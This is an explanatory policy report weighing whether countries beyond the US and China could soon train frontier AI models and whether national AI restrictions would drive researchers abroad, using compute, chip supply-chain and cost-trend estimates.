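# How fast countries without frontier AI programmes could build advanced AI, and whether national rules push researchers abroad

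## The two claims and what each would have to show

Rules on artificial intelligence are mostly national, while the companies, chips and people behind the most advanced systems can cross borders. Critics of strict rules draw two conclusions from this. The capacity claim is that a country gains little by restricting its own developers, because many other countries could build equally advanced systems within a few years. The displacement claim is that the restriction would push researchers and their work to places with looser rules. People often treat the two as one claim, but they need different evidence, and one could be true while the other is false.

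The argument became urgent again in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for tools to do this, according to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026), and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as fearmongering. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, replied that the country would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). President Trump took much the same position, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

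Amodei accepts part of the objection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. He wants to slow the pace and bring China in later if possible.

### Frontier models and who makes them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. To train one, a developer feeds a very large amount of data through thousands of specialised chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well. Running the finished model, called inference, uses computing power for every request. "Compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity used for both training and inference.

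The two jobs also differ in what they cost. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that running costs rise with the number of users in each country, while training costs the same however many people use the result. A developer can succeed at training a model and still struggle to run it for customers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which is an open-weight model that anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify. The best-known American models are closed, and customers can use them only through the developer's own service or a cloud company's.

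At the end of 2026, American firms, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the most advanced AI models, and Chinese firms follow closely. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot released the model in October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of three other leading American models at 53. By early December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put it about three months behind the best closed models.

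Other countries are far behind those two. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats France and Canada as boundary cases, because Mistral AI and Cohere train and release general-purpose models there but their estimated compute is below the frontier threshold. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, uses a looser definition of "frontier". Of the 164 such models in its sample for 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68, which leaves 17 for everyone else. The study finds little concentration by developer, since many companies compete, but concentration by nationality is high and has risen since 2023. The 2026 figure rests on only 23 models.

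### The capacity claim

Johnson's version of the argument depends on only one other country, which already has a frontier programme, meaning an organised effort able to train frontier models repeatedly. The broader claim, that many countries could build advanced AI, is vaguer. Amodei writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", which could mean six companies in two countries or a dozen governments. Whether the broader claim is true depends on three choices.

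The answer depends partly on what level of capability "advanced AI" means. If it means a competent general-purpose model, France and Canada have it now. If it means a model among the world's best, they don't. All fifty of the top-ranked models come from the United States and China, according to figures from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Some people in this debate mean superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability. Nobody has built one yet, so there are only forecasts of who could.

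Then there is the question of whether the target stands still. The compute needed to reach any fixed level of performance keeps falling, so, in Woodward and Rogoyski's words, "a determined state can always build last year's model". They do not find this very comforting, since such a state always trails the systems its adversaries may field. For an argument about regulation, though, the fixed target can be the relevant one. Suppose the United States only slowed its developers a little. The frontier would go on moving, and a newcomer would have to chase it. Suppose instead that the United States halted them. American models would stay where they were, and a newcomer would need to reach only that level, which is much the easier task. (Chinese firms, if they did not stop too, would soon be moving the frontier themselves.)

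Raschka's figure of "three months" is a lag, the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped. The two can differ because a follower may be learning from the leader's work as it goes. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), a summary of an online debate about pausing AI, gives an example: if the West were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years away, the West could pause for just under two years and still finish first. This works only if two years is China's catch-up time, which a two-year lag would not be enough to show.

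The last choice is whether a country builds alone or with help. Abecassis and colleagues use the term "frontier AI state" only for a country that can independently develop, deploy and continuously advance frontier models. They doubt that any single mid-sized economy could afford this without something close to a war-time economy. They think a group of such countries could pool enough computing capacity to produce frontier models in the next few years, but that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take significantly more investment. They also concede in their notes that the computing power would, in practice, have to come from American-produced chips. The memo argues for a multinational partnership, which is a reason to discount its optimism about pooling somewhat. On single countries, however, Woodward and Rogoyski reach the same conclusion, that no state outside the United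 States and China is credibly on a path to independent frontier capability.

The claim that other countries could quickly build advanced AI covers a wide range of abilities. At the low end, many countries could adapt an open-weight model on imported chips and get a system that would have impressed everyone a couple of years ago. The high end is training new frontier models repeatedly, which two countries can do. Anyone who argues that national rules are pointless needs evidence that other countries could get near the high end. They should also say where the chips would come from, because a country that builds on American hardware remains exposed to the US government, whose rules it is supposed to be undercutting.

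Proving that a rival exists does not settle the policy question. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States can slow down and keep its lead, because its real advantage is having about nine times China's AI compute, and its research lead is only a few months anyway. But he adds that the lead is worth little if China can steal model weights or train its own systems on the outputs of American ones. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei responds to the worry about China similarly, saying that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

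### The displacement claim

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose set out the displacement claim in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay for the debate that Alexander summarised. An open letter had asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Belrose predicted that if only some countries imposed a pause, there would be a brain drain "of the least safety-conscious AI researchers" to laboratories based in the others. These researchers might not have to leave home, because they could work remotely. She also expected illegal laboratories in the pausing countries to train their models on hardware abroad, where the authorities would be less likely to notice. Governments elsewhere would try to attract AI investment in the hope of getting ahead.

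These are predictions, and the list includes no migration figures. The most distinctive one concerns which researchers would leave. If the careless ones left, a small outflow could do more harm than its size suggests, because the people least inclined to take precautions would continue the work elsewhere. This is plausible but needs its own evidence, because family, pay and visas could easily matter more than caution in determining who moves.

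A commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made a related argument the same year. *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* objects that an American moratorium would have no force abroad, so governments and companies elsewhere would keep investing and the United States would fall behind in know-how and jobs. The commentary adds that enforcement at home would be hard too, because data and computing power, the ingredients of AI, are "readily accessible", unlike uranium or centrifuges, and violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower.

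That last contrast is now weaker for frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind them, and that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the standard unit of frontier training in 2026, draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. Small amounts of data and chips are easy to get, but a cluster of that size is hard to acquire or hide. The Brookings argument is also mostly about capacity. Its prediction is that foreign programmes would continue, which they might have done whatever Washington decided. Displacement is a causal claim, so somebody would have to show that the restriction increased activity abroad beyond the growth already under way.

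### Five premises

For a national rule to displace frontier research by driving researchers abroad, five things have to be true together.

1. The rule binds by place. A ban on training large models on a country's soil stops at the border. A rule attached to a person, a company or a product may not. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount. That order governed access to models and left research alone, but it turned on who somebody was, wherever they happened to be.

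2. Researchers are willing to leave. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and they hope to "call home" many of those now abroad. The count mixes people who work elsewhere with people who were merely born elsewhere. It measures ties. It does not show that anyone would pack.

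3. The destination has compute and money. Most countries have little of the first. Woodward and Rogoyski expect experts to migrate towards the greatest rewards and the most powerful AI infrastructure, and they offer this as a reason why national controls fail over time. At present, however, the same pull favours the United States and China, so it would work against a researcher's departure from either of them to almost anywhere else.

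4. The work survives the move. A researcher who emigrates takes knowledge along, but leaves behind colleagues, code, data and a cluster. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite abundant compute and data, partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers. If they are right, scattered departures would achieve less than the departure of a whole team.

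5. The destination stays less strict. Belrose expected other governments to exploit a pause, and some might. Leicht and Singer think Beijing's rejection of a slowdown probably reflects present geopolitics, and that it could change as Chinese companies see more evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. A researcher who moves to escape a rule may find a similar one arriving a few years later.

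Emigration needs all five, but Belrose's other two routes change the list. Someone who works remotely for a foreign laboratory does not have to be willing to leave, but stays within reach of the home country's courts, so this route depends on whether the rule covers that work. The staff of a hidden laboratory are also within reach of those courts and have to avoid detection, although in Belrose's scenario the cluster can operate openly in another country.

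The two claims are also in slight tension. If other countries can build frontier models without foreign researchers, it matters less whether researchers leave. If they need those researchers, they cannot yet build the models alone, and a government that kept its experts at home would be withholding expertise its rivals lack.

Some supporters of regulation also worry about displacement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that proposes an international halt to the development of superintelligence, writes that talent flight "exacerbates all these other problems" created by countries that stay outside such an agreement, even though it has an obvious motive to play the problem down. The team argues that relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful who relocated would give programmes elsewhere disproportionate capability.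 It also thinks a halt by the leading country alone would most likely be insufficient, because the country in second place would catch up and carry on. Belrose and the MIRI team both expect restrictions to push researchers abroad, though neither gives a figure for how many would go. Belrose treats the outflow as a reason not to pause, while the MIRI team wants a broad coalition, control of the chip supply and legal duties that still bind researchers who move abroad.

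## What training an advanced model takes, and how its cost falls

A researcher who moves abroad and a government that wants to catch up need the same things: chips, electricity, money, skilled colleagues and data. A newcomer with enough money can get some of the others within a year or two. The most advanced chips are harder to get, because every newcomer has to get them from the same few companies.

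### The inputs

AI chips are spread very unequally across countries. AI training runs on specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Analysts convert different types into "H100-equivalents", named after an Nvidia chip released in 2022. By that measure, American firms controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute in October 2025, China 15 per cent and Europe 5 per cent, according to *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that accompanies the memo by Abecassis and colleagues. That leaves roughly 5 per cent for everyone else. Such counts are rough. These shares imply that the United States has about five times China's compute, but Parrack puts the ratio at about nine.

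A country's share also overstates what any one project could use, because most of the chips are used for other work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power and cost behind AI, thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. But it estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 GPUs, and the European Union plans five sites with over 100,000 chips each by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski note that one American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, already has about 550,000.

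The time it takes to connect electricity is a bigger problem than its price. A 100,000-chip cluster that draws 150 megawatts, the middle of Woodward and Rogoyski's range, uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours a year. At an assumed eight cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $105 million. European industry pays roughly double the American price, which would add another $105 million, a small sum compared with the cost of the chips. But power and cooling infrastructure takes years to put in place, and a government can't shorten that time much by paying more for electricity.

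Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of the cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion. That may be a little low, because their figure of nearly $40 billion for a one-gigawatt data centre, scaled down to 130 to 180 megawatts, gives $5 billion to $7 billion. A developer can avoid most of this outlay by renting. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars for a single training programme at the 2026 frontier, and projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027.

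The final training run is only a small part of what a frontier developer spends. Researchers first run thousands of smaller experiments, and some large runs fail. Epoch AI estimates from press reports of Anthropic's projections that the company's expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training. Spending has since grown a great deal. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that the company's computing bill was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, although much of that pays for serving customers. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

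Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that research staff account for a quarter to half of the cost of developing a model. A rich government could match the salaries, but it would find it harder to buy what they call the "accumulated know-how of the frontier laboratories", which teams build up by training one large model after another.

AI models now do part of this research work, which favours whoever has the best models. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's research has accelerated over the past year and that 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from AI itself. Tadepalli thinks the AI share is below half, because Anthropic would also have bought more compute for its experiments. On either estimate, a newcomer would compete with researchers who have strong AI help, and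 would have to use whatever models it could rent or download.

Less is known about data, since developers disclose little about what they train on. Much of the raw text comes from the public web, which anyone can copy. Data for the later stage of training, reinforcement learning, is harder to get. In this stage the model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success, so the developer needs a large number of tasks with answers that a computer can check reliably. Companies build or buy these privately. Woodward and Rogoyski list training-quality data among the harder constraints, behind capital.

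### Why newcomers have to buy their chips

A country that wanted independence from foreign chips would have to reproduce several industries at once.

Chipmakers begin making an advanced processor by using light to project the pattern of its circuits onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of about 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Each machine contains parts from hundreds of specialised suppliers, including mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss makes. ASML spent roughly two decades developing the machines before chipmakers began using them for volume production in 2019.

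Making the chips takes experience as well as machines. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips designed by other firms, produces nearly all of the most advanced AI processors. Its advantage is largely its yield, the proportion of chips on a wafer that work, which engineers raise through long experience with hundreds of process steps. TSMC already knew the process it used at its Arizona factory, but it still took more than four years to go from announcing the factory in 2020 to volume production in late 2024.

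An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Three companies make almost all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. The manufacturer then joins the memory and processor on a common base, a step called advanced packaging. Packaging and memory, not the processors themselves, limited AI chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A country that built its own processor factory would therefore still have to wait for memory and packaging.

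China has tried harder than anyone to build such a chain at home, and it started with a large electronics industry. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an estimate that a data centre Huawei runs on its own Ascend chips in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's AI computing capacity. One site can't represent a whole country, and China also has foreign chips. Still, if the strongest challenger has only got this far after years of effort, a middle power starting now will not have a competitive chip industry by 2030. Even the United States depends on Dutch lithography and Taiwanese factories, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out.

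Newcomers will therefore buy or rent chips, and that can be quick. It also leaves them exposed to export controls.

### Two opposing cost trends

The cost of staying at the frontier rises every year, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls. People who argue about newcomers often cite only one of these trends. The formula in the next part uses both as yearly factors. Frontier cost is multiplied by g each year, and the cost of a fixed capability is divided by r.

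Estimates of g mostly lie between 2 and 3.5. Woodward and Rogoyski take theirs from Epoch AI's modelling, in which the hardware and energy cost of a final training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 and 3.5-fold a year from 2020. Scharre (2024), in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, had costs doubling every ten months, which makes g about 2.3. More recent spending figures are a little higher. You finds that compute spending has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but these totals include the cost of serving customers. Scharre assumed that growth would slow as costs approached tens of billions of dollars, the most that private companies could then pay. Woodward and Rogoyski think it may already be slowing because power, capital and data are running short. A reasonable middle value for g is 2.5.

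Scharre forecast that the cost of training a model at any given level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. The fifth root of 1,000 is 3.98, so r, the factor by which the cost falls each year, is about 4. Better algorithms were halving the compute needed for a given level of capability every eight to nine months, which cut it by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 a year. Cheaper and faster chips accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

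More recent evidence does not settle whether 4 is still right. Woodward and Rogoyski still use the eight-month doubling in 2026, but it comes from research published in 2024. They also say that a developer in 2026 could spend single-digit millions of dollars to reproduce a 2023 model that originally cost tens of millions to train. A tenfold fall over three years gives an r of only 2.2, but the ranges are wide enough to fit 4 as well. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods from 2026 are worth about a threefold gain in compute by themselves. Estimates based on test scores can come out well above 4, partly because test questions leak into the training data of later models and raise their scores. On balance 4 is a fair working figure, though it may be too low for the leading companies, whose research has sped up.

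The price of using a model, which is easily confused with the cost of training one, falls faster than any of these estimates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science with OpenAI's o3 cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

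That figure should not be used to estimate who can train a model. The price customers pay also depends on competition, profit margins and how efficiently a company serves its models. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition drives the price down. This fits their data, in which prices fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The price of use could also fall while the cost of training rises, if a company spends more on training a small model so that it is cheap to run.

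### The lag of a country that spends less

These two factors give a rough answer to how far behind a smaller budget puts a country. Suppose that a frontier training run costs C today and a follower can spend B. A model that was at the frontier s years ago cost C divided by g to the power s at the time, because frontier runs were cheaper then. Reproducing it has since become cheaper again, by a factor of r to the power s. Today it therefore costs C divided by (g × r) to the power s. The follower can afford the model for which this equals B, and solving for s gives:

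lag = ln(C/B) / ln(g × r)

If g is 2.5, r is 4 and today's frontier run costs $1 billion, then the frontier run of a year ago cost $400 million. Matching that model today costs a quarter as much, $100 million, so a country that spends a tenth of the frontier budget is one year behind. The frontier run of two years ago cost $160 million, and matching it today costs a sixteenth as much, $10 million, so a country that spends a hundredth of the frontier budget is two years behind.

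Those lags stay constant only if the follower's budget grows as fast as the frontier's, 2.5-fold every year. A government that starts at $100 million would have to spend nearly $10 billion five years later. If its budget stays fixed, the lag grows by ln(g)/ln(g × r), or about 0.4 years, each year, so a one-year lag becomes a three-year lag after five years. A fixed budget is the more realistic case, because government programmes usually get a set sum for several years.

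The exact value of r has little effect on the result unless the follower misses out on most algorithmic progress. The table shows the lag in years, with g held at 2.5.

| Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed capability (r) | Lag at a tenth of the frontier budget | Lag at a hundredth | Lag added each year by a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (better chips only) | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| 2.8 (better algorithms only) | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
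| 4 (Scharre's forecast) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 6 (faster progress) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The first row matters because followers don't automatically get the leaders' improvements. Scharre warned in 2024 that some leading companies had begun to withhold information about their best models, and that capabilities would spread more slowly if this continued. The practice has continued, and when METR assessed Anthropic's research in October 2026, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A follower that got none of the leader's new methods and invented none of its own would be at 1.5. Real followers are higher, since researchers publish, change jobs and have ideas of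 their own.

A comparison of the United States and China, the only pair of countries that allows a test, suggests that the formula can also be too pessimistic. If American compute is five to nine times China's and budgets follow the same ratio, the formula puts China 8 to 11 months behind. Raschka estimated that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by about four months since January. No plausible value of g or r brings the formula's result down to these figures. Chinese companies may put more of their chips into a few training runs than the national totals suggest, or they may gain from the leaders in ways the formula ignores, such as by training on the outputs of American models.

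The formula ignores several other things, most of which would hurt a new entrant more than they hurt China. It assumes that money turns directly into a model, but a team that has never trained a large model will waste some of its budget on failed runs. If half its runs fail, its effective budget is halved, which adds only about 0.3 years. Lacking the skill to complete any run would be far worse, and no value of B captures that. A government with enough money may also wait two years for chips to be delivered, or fail to get a licence for them.

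Research compute is probably the biggest omission. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. On that model, a laboratory with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of its research compute would progress at about 35 per cent of the leader's speed. To match the leader's speed, it would need between six and seven times as many researchers. The exponents are assumptions that nobody has measured well, but the model's reasoning is sound, because researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work.

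### Training below 10^26 operations

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms and says that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high.

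A training run of 10^26 operations would take about a month on 100,000 H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a common number format, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that in practice. Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 chips of a similar generation, would need about four months if it did nothing else. The run would take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost $140 million to $210 million at an assumed rent of two or three dollars per chip-hour.

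Dozens of governments could afford $200 million. If a frontier run costs no more than that, C equals B for all of them, and the formula gives a lag of zero. Yet among their countries, only the United States and China have frontier models. Something other than the size of the final run must be holding the others back, which is a serious problem for the view that compute alone keeps newcomers out.

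The main obstacles for a newcomer are probably knowledge and experiments. Kaplan's figure assumes Anthropic's methods, and a laboratory with last year's methods would need several times as many operations for the same result. Some of those methods improve a model without larger pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports from Kaplan's data that three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. The difference shows how much reinforcement learning can add. A newcomer would have to learn how to do that too, mostly by trial and error on its own chips.

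Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits the low figure for single runs if most of the compute goes into working out what to run. The estimated lag then depends heavily on the choice of C. If C is the cost of a $200 million final run, a government with $200 million is level with the frontier. If C is the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training, the same government has about a twentieth of the budget and is 1.3 years behind. If C is Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026, which ran at nearly $40 billion a year, the government is 2.3 years behind, though that overstates the gap because the total includes the cost of serving customers. A newcomer's lag would be near the low end of this range if it could copy the leader's methods, and near the high end or beyond it if it had to rediscover them.

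Kaplan said "most", and Nesov points out that this is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that the first Fable 5 model used 3 × 10^26. If the newest methods cut the compute needed to a third, matching that model today would take about 10^26 operations, and matching its successors would take more. Kaplan was arguing against relying on a single measure of pretraining to pace the frontier, which helps to explain why he stressed efficiency but is no reason to doubt his figure.

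The figure is bad news for governments that want to restrict training, even if newcomers remain far from the frontier. backslashN, the pseudonymous user who started the LessWrong thread, argues that it undermines proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. The American export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of the 2026 Claude models would have fallen below that threshold. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before its main obligations took effect. A hidden laboratory like the one Belrose predicted would also be easier to operate. With 25,000 chips, it could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about four months while drawing 30 to 45 megawatts, a quarter of what a 100,000-chip cluster needs.

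## How many countries could do it: the published counts

Published counts of countries active in advanced AI range from 2 to 67, mostly because their makers counted different things.

| Number | Of what | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Countries with a frontier developer | 2026 |
| 7 | Countries with at least one model in the world's top 200 | 2025 |
| 20 | Jurisdictions in a study of how middle powers regulate AI | 2026 |
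| 67 | Countries with at least one government-backed AI project | Mid-2026 |
| 235 | Notable models above 10^26 operations, from any country | Forecast for 2030 |

### Two countries or seven

The count of two depends on where the threshold is set. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* treats a country as having a frontier developer if a company with headquarters there has trained a general-purpose model using at least 10^26 operations, the threshold in a Californian law of 2025. On outside estimates of training compute in July 2026, none of the twenty jurisdictions had such a company, which leaves the United States and China. Kaplan's later disclosure implies that most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below the threshold, which makes the test look odd. But performance rankings also give a count of two, because the fifty top-ranked models are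 all American or Chinese.

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* of 2025 uses a looser standard and lists the seven countries that had at least one model among the world's top 200. The United States led with OpenAI's GPT-5. According to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026), China was 5.3 months behind, South Korea 5.9, France 7.0, the United Kingdom 7.7, Canada 7.8 and Israel 11.6.

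These are lags, so they don't show how long any of the six would need to catch up with a leader that stopped. Each country's lag also depends on a single model. Israel's figure comes from AI21 Labs' Jamba Large 1.7, according to the Israeli business news site CTech. Without that model, the count might have been six. A shorter list would have reduced the count further, and the top fifty of 2026 includes only the two leaders.

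The gaps also look small given the differences in hardware. Abecassis and colleagues put the AI compute of the G7 countries without the United States (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom) at 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, against 1,079,000 for the United States and 231,000 for China. If training budgets followed the same ratio, the formula in the previous section would put a country with all 79,000 nearly 14 months behind. Microsoft put France, which has only part of that compute, seven months behind. The formula also overestimated China's lag, perhaps for the same reasons. The tests may also understate the gaps, because a model can match an older rival's scores and still be worse at long or unusual tasks.

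Microsoft's more recent *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) measures how many people use AI and does not rank the countries that build it. Usage has little to do with the ability to build AI. The United Arab Emirates comes first, with 70.1 per cent of its working-age population using AI, though it was not among the seven builders. The United States comes 21st, with 31.3 per cent.

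### Twenty jurisdictions and 67 countries

In the governance study, researchers compared AI laws in twenty jurisdictions, so the sample is not a count of countries close to the frontier. They chose nineteen countries and the European Union for regional spread and for the languages the team could read, which is why Kenya, Nigeria and Peru are on the list. They then scored the sample on six equally weighted measures to show that it covered a wide range. Computing infrastructure is only part of one measure, and the others include defence and diplomatic agility. The sample includes South Korea, France, the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel, but also fourteen countries that had no model in Microsoft's top 200.

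The largest count of countries comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which tracks sovereign AI projects, meaning government-backed efforts to reduce dependence on foreign AI infrastructure, models or data. Its index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026).

The methodology paper for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets three conditions for including a project. The government must give the project documented and material support. The project must explicitly treat domestic AI capacity as a strategic asset. It must also involve a real investment in infrastructure, models or data, but the minimum is only $2 million of public money for infrastructure and $250,000 for a model or a dataset. CNAS set these minimums low to avoid mistaking a poor country's lack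 of money for a lack of ambition. If a government publishes no budget, CNAS judges the project's scale from other signs, such as the hardware or the size of the model.

These rules are sensible for tracking what governments want, but they make the index a poor guide to what countries can build. It overstates capability by including projects that governments have only announced, some of which, CNAS warns, may never materialise. It also understates capability by leaving out companies without government backing, however good their models are, although private companies built the leading models in both the United States and China.

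CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* also counts each project once, whatever its size. Its entries include a $3.54 billion cloud in Abu Dhabi with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a French supercomputer partition with 112 AMD processors, and shared computing at the University of Cape Town with a grant of about $4.2 million. Infrastructure makes up 59 per cent of the projects, models 32 per cent and data 9 per cent, so most of the 184 projects are not attempts to build a model.

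CNAS says that about 40 per cent of the model projects train a model from scratch, a record share, but its website lists 21 out of roughly 63, or a third. The difference may come from projects that don't disclose what they started from. On either figure, most governments adapt a model that somebody else has trained, which is easier. Of the 25 projects that name their base model, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta.

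About two-thirds of the from-scratch models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, and around seven are larger. China's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Training compute is a better guide than parameter count where the figures exist. South Korea's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them at a time, and it was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words). By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of 10^26. CNAS says that all the from-scratch models are far behind the frontier, though some are good enough for particular jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one to translate confidential documents, and it translated them better than one of Meta's models did.

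Few of the projects are independent of foreign technology. More than three-fifths have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, which amounts to about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplies the processors for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent between April and August 2026, which could reflect more independence or just less disclosure. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China doing without American technology in the near term.

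Disclosed investment is also concentrated, with ten countries accounting for roughly 90 per cent of it and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars, which might cover one large training run but not the experiments behind it. These totals mix money already spent with money governments have only promised. Forty per cent of the countries have a single project.

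The first candidates to consider for a new frontier programme are therefore the five followers on Microsoft's list, plus the two biggest spenders, the United Arab Emirates and Japan. None of these seven countries has reached the frontier yet.

Almost every country could train its own language model if the standard is low enough. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that Brazil or Mexico could train a "usable" model for $8 million to $14 million on H100 chips, or $19 million to $32 million on the older A100. Nearly any government could afford that. "Usable" here means that the model can support public services and that the country can inspect it for itself. A researcher leaving a frontier laboratory to escape regulation would probably want a bigger model.

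### Over 200 models by 2030

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects, in its median scenario, about ten models above 10^26 operations by 2026, about 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that threshold was Grok-3, which the American company xAI released in February 2025. These projections are counts of models and are not a forecast of how far the technology will spread.

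Epoch AI first projects the size of each year's largest training run from the money developers invest in hardware, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of a run. It then assumes that other models will be distributed below the largest one roughly as they have been since 2010, adjusted for how many it expects near the top. Finally, it estimates how many notable models will appear each year, draws that many at random from this distribution and counts those above the threshold. "Notable" means, roughly, that a model is state of the art, widely cited, widely used or historically important.

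The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The total is 61 models if investment stalls and the largest cluster in 2030 costs $30 billion, but 528 if the largest cluster costs $1 trillion and many developers spend heavily.

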